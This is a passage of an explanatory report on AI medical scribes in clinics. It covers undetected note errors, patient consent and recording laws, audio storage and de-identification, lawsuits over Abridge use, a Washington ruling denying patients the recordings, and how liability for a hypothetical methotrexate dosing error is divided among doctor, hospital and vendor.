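Harm from a scribe's error would be difficult to recognise. A surgeon who acts in July on the false diabetes entry may not know that a scribe drafted the March note. If a scribe leaves out breathlessness and a doctor diagnoses heart failure two months late, the case will probably look like a missed diagnosis.

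Individual doctors would also see few cases. If one visit in 100,000 led to harm, the 2.5 million visits at the Permanente Medical Group would have included about 25 cases of harm among more than 7,000 physicians, and almost all of those physicians would never have seen one. Someone would have to collect reports from the whole organisation to see a pattern, and would need the recordings to find the cause. A hospital that deletes audio after 30 days could suspend deletion for a visit as soon as anyone reports a suspected error in its note.

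## Consent, recording and the storage of conversations

The vendor usually stores the audio that an investigator would need after an error on its servers, and its contract with the hospital determines how long the audio stays there. Patients rarely see that contract. Much of what the public knows about where these recordings go comes from lawsuits filed by patients.

### Where the recording goes

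In April 2026, three patients of the Californian health systems Sutter Health and MemorialCare sued over the use of the Abridge scribe. *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed by their lawyers at Potter Handy, describes how an app on the clinician's phone or tablet records the whole conversation and sends the audio to servers outside the clinic, where software transcribes it and drafts the note.

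This part of the account fits how cloud-based scribes generally work. The plaintiffs also allege that the recordings stay on systems associated with Abridge, and that people may open them to fix faults, check quality or improve the company's models. They make these claims "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove.

Early AI scribes usually sent the recording, transcript and note to people at an outside company, who checked them before the doctor did. Newer versions skip this step, according to Gerke and Simon (2025) in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, a commentary in the *AMA Journal of Ethics*. Vendor staff may still be able to open a recording when something goes wrong.

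The signed note is the only record certain to be kept for years. Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, allegedly told a patient that his audio could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month. The Hawaii pilot and the network that Aslim and colleagues studied both had a 30-day limit. All three used Abridge, so the one-month limit may be usual for that company but not for the industry.

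A deletion date also applies only to the original file. If a vendor has already made a de-identified copy or trained a model on the conversation, deleting the audio does not remove the copy or reverse the training.

In 2020, Abridge said publicly that it had used 10,000 hours of transcribed conversations from "fully informed and consenting patients". In *Does AI belong in the exam room?*, Sisson could not determine whether the company now also trains its models on the conversations that hospitals send it for note-writing, and Abridge did not answer his request for comment.

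Abridge's website refers patients to their provider's privacy notice. Sisson looked for Sharp's and found a notice dated 14 April 2003.

### What HIPAA requires of a vendor

HIPAA, the American health privacy law, applies to hospitals, clinics and insurers, and to the companies, called "business associates", that handle patients' information for them. Gerke and Simon think a scribe vendor probably counts as a business associate. In *Health Care Providers Face Lawsuit Over Use of AI Note-Taking Platform*, the law firm Feldesman reminds hospitals that a business associate has to sign a special contract before it starts work.

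In that contract, the vendor agrees to use the information only for permitted purposes, protect it and report breaches. It must hold its own subcontractors, such as a cloud storage company, to the same terms. When the contract ends, it must return or destroy the information if feasible.

HIPAA doesn't require hospitals to ask patients before recording them. Providers may share patient information without permission for treatment, payment and their own operations, and writing the medical record falls within those purposes. Abridge describes its product as "100% HIPAA-compliant", which refers to how the company handles recordings and doesn't mean that anyone will ask patients before recording them.

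Nor does HIPAA set a date for deleting the audio. A hospital that wants a limit has to write one into the contract.

HIPAA no longer applies to information once someone has de-identified it. A vendor can then keep the data, sell it or train a model on it, provided its contract with the hospital allowed it to de-identify the data. One accepted method is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, most dates and biometric identifiers such as voice prints. Whoever removes them must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. The other method is to have a qualified expert conclude that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

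### Why a voice is hard to de-identify

An editor can remove the names from a transcript and keep the text useful, but a recording still contains the patient's voice, which could identify her. Software can calculate a numerical profile of that voice, as an AI scribe does to tell speakers apart, and compare it with her voice in a video she has posted online.

A transcript that doesn't name the patient may still identify her if it mentions a rare disease, a small town and her job as the school's head teacher. Gerke and Simon warn that people can re-identify supposedly anonymous data fairly easily by combining it with other data sets.

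A developer can protect a recording by digitally altering the speaker's voice, or by destroying the audio and keeping only a de-identified transcript. But destroying the audio makes it harder to find errors in the clinical note.

Altering the voice can disadvantage some patients. Speech recognition makes extra errors for people with aphasia, and engineers need recordings of how they really speak to reduce those errors. Disguising the voice may smooth out the features the software has to learn. These patients also face a greater privacy risk, since an unusual voice is easier to recognise. Asking volunteers for recordings, with a full explanation, would avoid much of the conflict, though it is slower and more expensive than using data from visits that vendors already process.

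Canadian regulators apply stricter rules than HIPAA. According to the Canadian law firm BLG (2026), a vendor in Ontario needs valid consent for any secondary use unless the risk of re-identification is "very low", and the province's regulator indicates that audio almost never meets that test. British Columbia's regulator considers that voice data usually remains personal information even after de-identification. BLG concludes that the rules effectively prevent vendors from training models on these recordings.

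British Columbia's guidance also distinguishes between uses of information that a quick request for consent tends to combine. The regulator, OIPC, notes that the clinician collects information to provide care, while the AI scribe uses it for several purposes. The clinic needs legal authority for each purpose and for collecting information about anyone else in the room.

### What patients agree to when they know more

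The amount of detail in the explanation affects whether patients consent to AI documentation. Lawrence and colleagues studied this during a pilot, using surveys and interviews with 18 clinicians and 103 patients, and published the results in *JAMA Network Open* in July 2025. About four in five patients were willing to consent after a basic explanation, compared with a little over half after a fuller one that covered the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved.

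The sample is small and the question was about willingness, which can differ from what people do when a doctor is waiting for an answer. But if the drop is even roughly accurate, many patients who agree after a short explanation would refuse if they knew more.

In Abridge's fairly short suggested wording, the doctor tells the patient that a tool will record the conversation to help write the note, explains that this allows more attention for the patient, and asks whether that is all right. The wording doesn't mention AI, an outside company or where the audio goes.

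When a patient is asked for consent, one extra sentence naming the vendor and the deletion date would tell her most of what she needs to know. She can't object to a company keeping her voice if nobody mentions the company. The rest of the explanation can be brief, because a long list of storage arrangements can make routine processing sound dangerous. Hospitals already send blood samples to outside laboratories without describing the laboratories' computers.

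### Signs, forms and spoken questions

Clinics can seek consent in several ways, and many combine them.

| Method | What the clinic does | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sign or general notice | Announces on a poster or in its privacy notice that it records visits | The patient may never read it |
| Opt-out | Records everyone except patients who object | A patient has to know about the recording and speak up |
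| Written form | Collects a signature before the visit or once a year | The form gets lost among other paperwork, and the patient may have forgotten it by the next visit |
| Spoken question | Has the clinician or an assistant ask at the start of the visit | Refusing in person is awkward, and there may be no proof of the answer |

After the Sharp lawsuit, Sisson asked other San Diego providers what they did. UC San Diego Health, which uses Nabla, has an annual written consent form and also asks everyone in the examination room for verbal consent at every visit. Kaiser Permanente said its care teams should ask patients and anyone with them for permission. Rady Children's Hospital required consent in a limited pilot, and Scripps Health declined to discuss whether it used an AI scribe.

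UC San Diego's approach is the most thorough of these. Patients have time to read the details on the form and can change their minds when asked, and asking everyone includes companions, such as a daughter who came to help. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told Sisson that asking for consent "once every 10 years is not enough." She said consent should be separate from the other paperwork and that patients should be able to withdraw it.

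If a doctor asks for spoken consent while the app is already running, she records the patient without permission for a few seconds. If she starts it after the patient agrees, the recording contains no evidence of the agreement. She can avoid both problems by asking first, starting the app and then briefly confirming the patient's answer aloud.

### Refusing in the middle of a visit

Gerke and Simon discuss a hypothetical patient, XY, who follows the consent process fully. XY wants to ask a new doctor whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms might be causing some symptoms, and doesn't want that conversation recorded. The consent form states that refusing won't affect care, so XY refuses.

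On the day of the visit, the medical assistant says most patients consent, and doesn't know how to proceed without the scribe. The doctor explains that she relies on it for her notes and asks whether XY has a specific concern. XY can't answer honestly without mentioning the drugs, feels awkward and agrees to the scribe. At the end, the doctor asks if there is anything else, and XY says no.

An auditor reviewing this visit would find a recorded consent and a complete note. The doctor would never learn that her patient had an unasked question about drugs and symptoms, and comparing the note with the audio would not reveal it.

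Gerke and Simon explain why patients give in. They may fear the doctor will label them difficult, and a question like hers puts the burden on the patient to justify a refusal. Patients who find medical information hard to follow, or who grew up deferring to authority, may be especially reluctant to object. Some can't go elsewhere because of their insurance or a lack of reliable transport.

The law of informed consent probably wouldn't help XY. It usually covers treatments and procedures, and Gerke and Simon doubt that it requires doctors to disclose a tool that plays no part in their decisions. California's disclosure law for clinical messages written by generative AI covers only messages to patients, and it doesn't apply if a clinician has read and reviewed them.

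Gerke and Simon recommend that hospitals wanting to exceed the legal minimum show patients a short video about the scribe, its benefits, its privacy risks and what the hospital does about those risks. Staff should be ready to answer questions afterwards, and doctors can explain that they check each note before filing it. Patients should have easy online access to their notes and know how to request a correction, without being made to feel that catching errors is their job.

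They also want hospitals to set up and monitor ways of working without the scribe. This would have helped XY more than a video, since XY had already understood the choice and made it. The clinic had promised care without the scribe but had no plan for providing it. Elsayed's proposal that patients should be able to refuse without penalty also depends on doctors still having the skill and time to write notes themselves.

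A hospital that tells patients they can refuse to be recorded could test this by counting refusals. If 40 doctors each see hundreds of patients and no patient ever refuses, the most likely explanation is that patients don't feel free to refuse.

### Mental health visits

Mental health care often involves subjects that patients hesitate to discuss on a recording. In June 2026, The Markup reported in *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* that mental health providers increasingly use AI to record conversations, and that both patients and practitioners were worried about privacy. CapRadio also ran the story in 2026 under the same title, emphasizing mental health professionals at Kaiser who want more safeguards around the tool.

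Their objection carries some weight because they are among the people the scribe is supposed to help. But it doesn't show how many patients hold back when a scribe is on, and nobody has good measurements of this.

Consent to recording also becomes outdated faster in therapy than in most other care. A patient who agrees to it in the first session, when the subject is poor sleep, may be describing abuse by the sixth. If the therapist asks again and shows her how to pause the app, she can choose whether the more sensitive conversations are recorded.

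HIPAA gives special protection to "psychotherapy notes", which are a mental health professional's own notes about what a patient said in a counselling session, kept separate from the rest of the record. A provider needs the patient's written authorisation for most disclosures of them. The category excludes basic facts such as the diagnosis, medication and treatment plan. It also excludes notes in the ordinary medical record, so any notes an AI scribe files there don't qualify.

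A therapist writing by hand might put "discussed conflict at home" in the ordinary record and keep the details in her private notes. An AI scribe that drafts straight into the electronic health record may include those details, where other staff with access to the chart can read them and the extra protection for private notes doesn't apply. Castro and colleagues found higher levels of recorded psychiatric symptoms in AI-drafted notes from ordinary annual check-ups, so the concern extends beyond therapy. A template that keeps the entry short would reduce the problem, but the full conversation would stay on the vendor's servers until the vendor deleted the audio.

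### One-party and all-party consent

Since HIPAA doesn't require permission and informed consent law probably doesn't either, patients mostly rely on laws against secret recording. Legislators wrote these with telephone taps and hidden microphones in mind.

The federal Wiretap Act normally allows one person in a conversation to record it without telling the others. A doctor is part of the conversation, so her own consent is usually enough. Many states, including Ohio, have the same rule.

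California, Pennsylvania and Washington are among the states that generally require everyone in a private conversation to consent to its being recorded. In a California clinic, the patient and the clinician must both consent before the recording starts, according to *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* in Becker's Hospital Review. The requirement also covers a relative who joins the conversation. A health system that works in several states can avoid tracking the differences between them by asking everyone for consent in every state.

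The one-party rule does not apply to someone who records in order to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Gerke and Simon give the example of *US v. Hollern*, in which a court convicted a chiropractor under the federal act. His patients had signed forms allowing him to record them for medical purposes, but he used the recordings to teach other chiropractors how to persuade patients to pay in advance for long courses of treatment.

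A signed consent form protects a clinic only for the uses it covers. A form that permits recording "to help write your note" provides weak support for using the same audio to develop a product.

Patients can't sue under HIPAA, but the exception can bring HIPAA into a wiretap claim. In April 2026, a federal judge in Oregon let a patient pursue such a claim against a fertility clinic that had used a LinkedIn tracking tool on its website. The judge reasoned that giving LinkedIn the patient's health information could violate HIPAA, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oregon Fertility Clinic Patient Advances LinkedIn Privacy Suit* (2026). A scribe vendor with a proper contract is in a much stronger legal position than an advertising platform, so the ruling would help a patient mainly if the vendor had gone beyond its contract.

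Courts also disagree about whether a software vendor counts as a third party to the conversation. Some treat the vendor as an extension of the business that hired it, like a tape recorder on the doctor's desk. Others treat it as a third party if it could use the conversation for its own purposes, even if it never does.

Susan Illston, a federal judge in California, took the second view in August 2025 in a case about an AI assistant that takes pizza orders, described in Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). She allowed the claims to go forward but didn't decide whether anyone had broken the law. If judges apply her reasoning to scribes, a clause that lets the vendor use recordings to improve its product could create a legal risk before the vendor has used any.

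### The lawsuits

Four lawsuits now challenge the use of AI scribes under these laws, and all involve Abridge. That may be more because many large health systems use Abridge than because of how it compares with other products. None has yet led to a reported ruling on whether the recordings were illegal.

Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego Superior Court on 26 November 2025. He alleges that a clinic recorded his appointment that July without telling him, and that he found out only when he read his notes. He also alleges that the scribe automatically inserted statements that patients had been told about the recording and had consented (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). According to the lawsuit, the clinic apologised and acknowledged the recording when he complained.

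If the allegation about consent is true, the note contains an unusual kind of false statement. Like an invented examination finding, it misleads the next doctor, but it also removes the evidence that the clinic did anything wrong. A doctor reviewing a draft for medical errors could easily miss a standard sentence at the end. The sentence could have come from a template that assumes every clinician asks for consent, in which case the language model didn't cause the error.

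Saucedo wants damages, corrected records and an order blocking the scribe unless Sharp obtains proper consent. He hopes to represent other patients, and his lawyers estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 of them. California law allows $5,000 per violation, so one violation per patient would come to at least $500 million. A court could award that much only if it accepted the claim, the class and the estimated number of violations. Sharp told Sisson that patient safety and privacy were its top priorities but that it couldn't comment on pending litigation.

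Patients of Sutter Health and MemorialCare filed a case in federal court in northern California on 8 April 2026. They allege that they received no clear notice that an AI system would record them or that their conversations would leave the clinic. According to HIPAA Journal, they are suing under wiretap and state privacy law and don't allege a HIPAA violation.

Besides the $5,000 under California's recording law, they cite $1,000 for negligent release of medical information, which requires no proof of harm, and up to $10,000 under the federal act. The federal claim looks harder to win, because the doctors were parties to the conversations and presumably agreed to record them. The medical information claim is also difficult, because California generally requires a patient's authorisation before a provider discloses their information but makes an exception for companies that process medical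 data on the provider's behalf. The recording claim is simpler and depends mainly on whether the patients agreed to be recorded.

On 5 November 2026, O'Brien reported a new class action in Pittsburgh over the use of Abridge at Allegheny Health Network, a hospital group owned by Highmark Health (*Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*). The plaintiffs mainly claim that recording visits with AI violates Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. They also claim emotional distress and unjust enrichment, meaning that someone profited unfairly at the patients' expense. The case is at an early stage, and the public account so far comes from the patients' side.

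Highmark also owns an insurance company. When it announced its agreement with Abridge (2025), it planned to use the technology for clinical notes and for prior authorisation, in which an insurer approves a treatment before paying for it. The companies wanted authorisation to happen during the conversation. Faster approvals could benefit patients, but someone who agreed to the technology being used for her doctor's notes has not obviously agreed to its use for prior authorisation.

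The plaintiffs will need to give details of their recorded visits. In February 2026, a federal judge dismissed a case brought under the same Pennsylvania law over tracking software on a health system's website, because the plaintiffs hadn't specified what they did on the site. Inside Class Actions' *Pennsylvania Court Dismisses WESCA Suit Alleging Use of Analytics Tools* (2026) quotes the judge's distinction between a "law-school hypothetical" and an actionable dispute. A patient who can name the date, doctor and subject of a recorded visit should find that standard easier to meet.

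In the most recent case, a parent sued Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio over recordings of children and their families. Van Alstin (2026) reported the case on 29 November in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*. The parent, whose two children received care that included mental health services, alleges that nobody mentioned the scribe. The lawsuit also alleges that Abridge used families' conversations to improve its products and that the hospital did not obtain proper consent for this. The hospital told Van Alstin that it strongly disputes the allegations and uses secure, HIPAA-compliant technology.

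Van Alstin writes that the case has been granted class-action status. That would be surprisingly early, because judges usually decide whether a case can represent a whole group only after both sides have exchanged evidence. "Proposed class action" is a safer description.

The parent also alleges that the hospital had adopted Abridge across all its clinics by May 2025, but a local television station reported around that time that about a quarter of providers used it. Both could be true if every clinic had access and most clinicians did not use it. The level of use matters to the lawsuit because it affects how many families the hospital might have recorded.

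The alleged use of the recording for training matters more here than in the Californian cases because Ohio requires only one party's consent to record. If the clinician's consent made the recording lawful, the family would have to show that it was later handled unlawfully. The hospital's contract with Abridge and evidence of what the company did with the audio would probably settle much of that dispute.

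### Can a patient have the recording?

The audio of Saucedo's appointment might show whether anyone asked for his consent. The visit was in July and he sued in November, so if the vendor followed the one-month deletion schedule he describes, the recording no longer existed when the case began. A patient who wants such a recording has to request it quickly, and a court in Washington State has ruled that the clinic can refuse.

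Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* reports that Gail Renee Raphael's doctor at the Vancouver Clinic in Washington withdrew from her care at the end of a telehealth visit in March 2026. They had discussed the doctor's unsuccessful attempts to find a rheumatologist to treat her, and Microsoft's DAX scribe had recorded the conversation. Raphael asked for the audio, and then asked the Clark County Superior Court to order the clinic to hand it over.

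Washington patients have a right to see and copy their recorded health care information, except information compiled and used solely for litigation, quality assurance, peer review or administrative purposes. In an order dated 7 August 2026, the judge ruled that the recording fell under this exception. The judge took "administrative purpose" to mean an institution's internal operation or use, and found that helping doctors prepare the written record met that definition.

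In *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, Henry describes the decision as one of the first in the country on this technology. She writes for the American Medical Association, which had joined the state's medical and hospital associations in a brief supporting the clinic. The groups compared the audio to dictation and handwritten notes, which doctors use and then discard. In their view, only the final note reflects the doctor's professional judgement and is used to provide care.

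The comparison with handwritten notes fits the recording's purpose better than its content. Notes contain what the doctor chose to write down, while the audio also contains the patient's own words in full. A patient who disputes the doctor's account wants the recording because nobody has filtered it.

The meaning of "solely" could also be disputed. A doctor who replays the audio to check which dose the patient mentioned is using it to get the treatment right as well as to finish her paperwork. The Washington State Legislature recognises in the act that a patient has a continuing interest in how others use and disclose her information, even when someone other than a provider holds it. That statement supports Raphael's general position but doesn't give her a right to a copy.

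The ruling makes errors harder to prove. Suppose a patient reads in her notes that she agreed to stop a drug, but she remembers the doctor telling her to continue it. If the clinic refuses to correct the note, the recording could settle the dispute. Without it, her only evidence is her memory, which a signed medical record contradicts, even though the clinic may still be able to listen to the audio.

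Clinics have reasonable grounds for not keeping every recording for a long time, but these don't justify refusing a patient a copy of one that still exists. If recordings were part of the medical record, clinics might have to store them for years, and a data breach would then expose patients' voices along with their notes. Some clinics would respond by deleting the audio as soon as the draft was ready, which would leave patients with no more evidence than they have now.

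Other courts don't have to follow the trial judge's decision, which concerns a patient's request under Washington's records law. The medical associations also argued for protection from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence, but the finding that Henry quotes covers only the records law. A patient who sued might still obtain a recording if the vendor hadn't deleted it.

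A patient could instead make her own recording on her phone. In Washington, she would first need the doctor's consent.

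## Who answers for an error

In a hypothetical US case, a woman with rheumatoid arthritis takes 15 mg of methotrexate once a week. Her doctor tells her to continue, but the AI scribe's draft lists "methotrexate 15 mg daily", and the doctor signs it. Three weeks later, a colleague covering the clinic renews the prescription from the note. Daily methotrexate can stop the bone marrow from making blood cells, and after nine days the patient is in intensive care with a severe infection.

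AI scribes do make mistakes like this. A presentation on the website of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, describes a patient with serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The clinicians decided to stop the drug, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus."

No court is known to have decided who pays for such an error. In September 2026, Brady reported that no public malpractice cases had been tied to AI scribes. Bill Satterwhite, a doctor and lawyer quoted in the article, cautioned, "that doesn't mean there are zero". Malpractice claims often take years, and many end in private settlements. For now, lawyers have to apply general rules to the patient, her doctor, the hospital and the vendor.

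### The doctor who signed

Malpractice is mostly a matter of state law in the United States. A patient who sues for negligence has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, that the doctor fell below the expected standard, that this failure caused an injury, and that the injury led to losses.

A doctor's duty covers the record as well as the treatment. American courts have held that doctors must prepare competent records, and that a documentation failure can count as the cause of an injury such as wrong-site surgery, according to *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes* in the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts. Doctors keep this responsibility when they use an AI scribe.

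Whether a doctor was negligent in signing a note with an error depends on what a reasonably careful doctor would have done, which expert witnesses usually dispute. The patient's lawyer would point out that the wrong dose was in the medication list, which even Elsayed's minimum review includes. If the computer's log shows that the doctor signed four seconds after opening the draft, she will have trouble arguing that she read it.

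She could reply that her colleague and the pharmacist should also have questioned daily methotrexate, a well-known and dangerous mistake. That might reduce her share of the damages, but it probably wouldn't clear her, because a doctor can expect colleagues to rely on her notes.

Losing the recording could hurt the doctor more than the patient. Earlier prescriptions for one dose a week are enough to show that the note was wrong, but the doctor needs the audio to show that she said the right thing and the software changed it. If the vendor deletes recordings after 30 days, it will delete this one at about the time the patient reaches intensive care.

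An error can also damage the rest of the doctor's defence. Doctors have long relied on documentation for legal protection (Medical Economics, 2026). If the patient's lawyer finds an examination in the note that never took place, a jury may doubt the parts that are true.

Organisations that defend and insure doctors tell them to check everything they sign. Medical Protection, which supports doctors in the UK facing claims and complaints, set out its advice in *AI scribe tools are missing essential non-verbal cues* in September 2026. It says doctors are responsible for making sure that the software's notes are clear, accurately reflect the consultation and don't omit potentially relevant information. They should also get training and document the patient's consent.

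TMLT, a malpractice insurer in Texas, warns that doctors may review notes less carefully as they get used to an AI scribe. Sara Gerke, the legal scholar who co-wrote the case of patient XY, told the AMA Journal of Ethics (2025) that clinicians should look for hallucinated, missing and incorrect information before clicking "okay".

Professional regulators take a similar position. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, requires them to keep clear, accurate and legible records whatever tool they use. In the United States, the Federation of State Medical Boards advised in 2024 that doctors who choose to use AI are responsible for how they respond to its output.

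This advice doesn't settle how much checking is enough. If a hospital adopts a written minimum, its doctors have a standard they can meet, and injured patients can use a doctor's failure to meet it as evidence against that doctor.

### The hospital that bought the scribe

If the doctor is an employee, her hospital is normally liable for her negligence at work, even if it chose and managed the scribe perfectly. This is called vicarious liability. Many American doctors are independent contractors, though, which can make this claim harder to establish.

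The patient could also argue that the hospital itself was negligent. In Pennsylvania, for example, courts have recognised since 1991 that a hospital has its own duties to patients, including keeping equipment safe and adopting adequate rules. Her claim would be much stronger if nobody had acted on earlier reports from other doctors that the scribe confused weekly and daily doses.

Her lawyers would want to know who chose the settings and wrote the training materials. According to the consultancy EisnerAmper, the complaint in one patient privacy lawsuit already refers generically to informatics staff and employees who deal with vendors as possible defendants, which suggests that system configuration and workflow decisions could become evidence.

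Not having tested its scribe is a poor defence for a hospital when published studies have shown that scribes make serious medication errors. A hospital might worry that testing will create evidence against it, and it would be in a bad position if it found the methotrexate error in a test and changed nothing.

Unequal error rates could create a separate problem. The American Medical Association (AMA) says in its principles that a federal anti-discrimination rule requires doctors to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. The AMA opposed this part of the rule. It is unclear whether the rule covers a tool that only writes notes. Either way, a hospital that knows its AI scribe is less accurate for patients with aphasia has a good reason to offer them another method.

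In England, a patient harmed in an NHS hospital would normally claim against the NHS trust that runs it, and a state-backed scheme would pay any compensation. A similar scheme covers NHS work by GPs. A doctor in England is therefore less likely to pay compensation personally, but carelessly signing a record could still lead to a complaint to the General Medical Council.

### The vendor that built it

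The patient could sue the vendor for negligence, for example because it released an update without testing whether the software transcribed doses correctly. She could also use product liability law, which in most American states can make a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful.

American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product or a service. If a court treats the scribe as a product, the patient must still show a defect, such as an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. Many states require her to show that a safer design was feasible. She might argue that the vendor could have designed the scribe to compare the draft with her existing prescription and highlight the conflict. The test in which rewritten instructions reduced GPT-4's major omissions would also help show that vendors can reduce errors without inventing new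 technology.

The vendor would answer that it had sold a drafting tool and told doctors to check every draft. An Alabama case that reached the state's Supreme Court in 2023 offers some support for this defence. It concerned a patient's death and a screening tool for heart abnormalities. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the developer escaped liability because its licence gave doctors the final say on treatment.

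The comparison with a scribe is imperfect. A doctor has to interpret a screening result before deciding what to do, but in the methotrexate case the doctor had already made the right decision, and the software recorded a different one.

A new EU Product Liability Directive will give patients a clearer route to compensation. It expressly includes software and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient won't have to prove the vendor's negligence, and the vendor can't exclude its liability to her by contract. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence, and in some technically complex cases they will be able to presume that the product was defective. A vendor could still argue that an occasional error in a draft meant for review doesn't make the product defective.

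England's main product liability law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, covers goods and electricity. Whether it covers software sold without a physical product is unsettled.

### How a contract moves the cost

The contract between the hospital and the vendor usually can't take away the patient's right to sue, because she didn't sign it. But it can determine whether the hospital or the vendor ends up paying. The figures in the table are invented.

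| Contract term | What it does | Effect in the methotrexate case |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to review | Makes clinicians responsible for checking every draft | Helps the vendor argue that the doctor's missed check caused the injury |
| Liability cap | Limits what the vendor owes the hospital, for example to one year's fees | If the hospital pays $4 million in compensation and the cap is $300,000, the hospital bears at least $3.7 million |
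| Indemnity | Requires one side to cover certain losses of the other | If the hospital gave the indemnity, it may have to repay the vendor's legal costs and damages |
| Confidentiality | Restricts what the hospital can reveal about the product | Other hospitals may not hear about the dosing error |

An older Health Data Management article, *Why legal questions surround the use of voice technology in care delivery*, reported that AI developers tended to use licences to leave the health care provider fully liable, and that most malpractice policies at the time wouldn't cover a misdiagnosis caused by an AI system. A doctor should therefore ask her insurer in writing whether her policy covers errors in AI-drafted notes.

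*AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, warns American hospitals that vendors may resist broad indemnities, especially when they use data to improve models for other customers. A large health system can negotiate over this, but a practice with four doctors will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms or choose another product.

A 2026 opinion piece on KevinMD, a website for clinicians' commentary, argues that companies lose doctors' trust when their terms put all the risk of the model's mistakes on the doctor's licence. It calls for vendors to make clear performance claims, define the product's intended use and offer real indemnification. It also suggests investors ask founders how they divide liability, arguing that those with only a disclaimer haven't thought about how their product might fail.

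The AMA has taken up the same complaint. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's October framework divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems, and criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses. In November, the association went further and called for federal and state laws to protect doctors when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

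The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in shifting liability to others. Its proposal might protect them less than it appears to. The intended use of a scribe includes reading the draft, so the protection presumably wouldn't cover a doctor who signed without reading. A doctor who read the note but missed one wrong word would have a better claim to it.

Compulsory insurance is the part most likely to help patients, because a small vendor that loses a large lawsuit may be unable to pay the compensation it owes.

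### Should the signer be responsible?

One reason to hold the doctor responsible is that she heard what was said, knew the correct dose and had the last chance to correct the note. Nobody at the vendor could have known from the text alone that the patient took her tablets weekly, though the dose should have looked suspicious.

Some errors look so plausible that they are almost impossible to spot from the note alone. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes one from Fox and colleagues' test of three commercial AI scribes. A clinician suggested a thumb spica, a splint for the base of the thumb, but then decided on a wrist brace. The note recorded the spica as applied.

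Responsibility also gives doctors a reason to read. If vendors paid for every error, a busy doctor would have less to lose by skimming.

One argument against holding the doctor solely responsible is that she controls only part of the risk. She can read each draft more carefully, but she can't inspect the model, change its instructions or delay an update. She may not even know that an update has happened. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that "you can't just hold the end user responsible".

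Experiments suggest that even careful people miss many of a machine's errors, so holding doctors liable for the errors they miss won't bring the number of missed errors close to zero. The vendor can correct a recurring dosing error for all its customers with a single fix.

The AMA gives particular weight to whether a doctor had a choice. Its policy says hospitals, insurers and vendors should be responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a specific product. This distinction is sensible, but a doctor who is formally free to turn the scribe off can't easily do so if appointments leave no time to write notes by hand.

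In the methotrexate case, the doctor should bear some responsibility, because checking the medication list takes seconds and the mistake was dangerous. The vendor's share should grow if it knew about the problem or skipped an obvious test, and the hospital's should grow if it ignored reports or gave its doctors no time to check. To divide responsibility this way, a court would need the vendor's test results, the hospital's error reports and the original recording, none of which the patient has at the start.

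### What a hospital can control

A hospital can do most to protect itself before it signs the contract. It can ask for the vendor's error rates for medications and allergies, notice before each update, and a duty to preserve audio as soon as someone reports harm. It can also ask for a higher liability cap and audit rights, which would let it examine the vendor's records and test the product. Elsayed proposes audit rights but says little about what a hospital should inspect. For a dosing error, the useful records would be the model version, its instructions, the transcript and the draft before editing.

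Testing should include the drugs for which a small change is most dangerous. A hospital could script 20 conversations about weekly methotrexate, including some where the patient or doctor also mentions tablets taken daily. If the scribe records methotrexate as daily even once, the hospital can require doctors to confirm every methotrexate entry or switch the scribe off for those visits. It should repeat the test after every update to the scribe.

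Few figures show how common local testing is. In the American Hospital Association's 2023 technology survey, about 60% of the hospitals that used predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on their own data, and fewer than half had checked them for bias. Those models do jobs such as warning of sepsis, so the figures don't cover scribes. Hospitals may test scribes less, because many buyers see them as office software. Medical Brief, covering a 2025 report from a *JAMA* summit on medical AI, quotes the remark that "the tools that are most adopted have been least evaluated."

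Elsayed's accountability matrix covers monitoring performance, making corrections, managing incidents and communicating with patients. She lets each hospital decide who performs these duties. The table shows one way to fill in the matrix for the methotrexate case.

| Duty | Person responsible | What that person does |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring performance | Head of clinical informatics | Repeats the dosing tests after each update and tracks reported errors |
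| Making corrections | Doctor who signed the note | Corrects the note, the medication list and any letters that repeat the dose |
| Managing incidents | Patient safety officer | Tells the vendor to preserve the audio that day, and searches other records for daily methotrexate |
| Communicating with the patient | Treating doctor and a senior manager | Explain what happened, including that software drafted the note |

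The most urgent task after treating the patient is searching other records, because the scribe may have made the same mistake in a colleague's notes. A committee that meets once a month is too slow for this and is better suited to deciding whether to keep the product. Elsayed wants the committee to include clinical leaders, IT, compliance and privacy staff, and patient advocates.

The AMA's guide for health systems is in some ways more practical. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems* describes eight steps, from making executives accountable to evaluating vendors and preparing the organisation for launch, with worksheets and sample forms. Hospitals following the guide also define permitted and prohibited uses, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA issues AI guidance for health systems*. For example, a hospital could prohibit the scribe from adding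 drugs to the medication list without separate confirmation.

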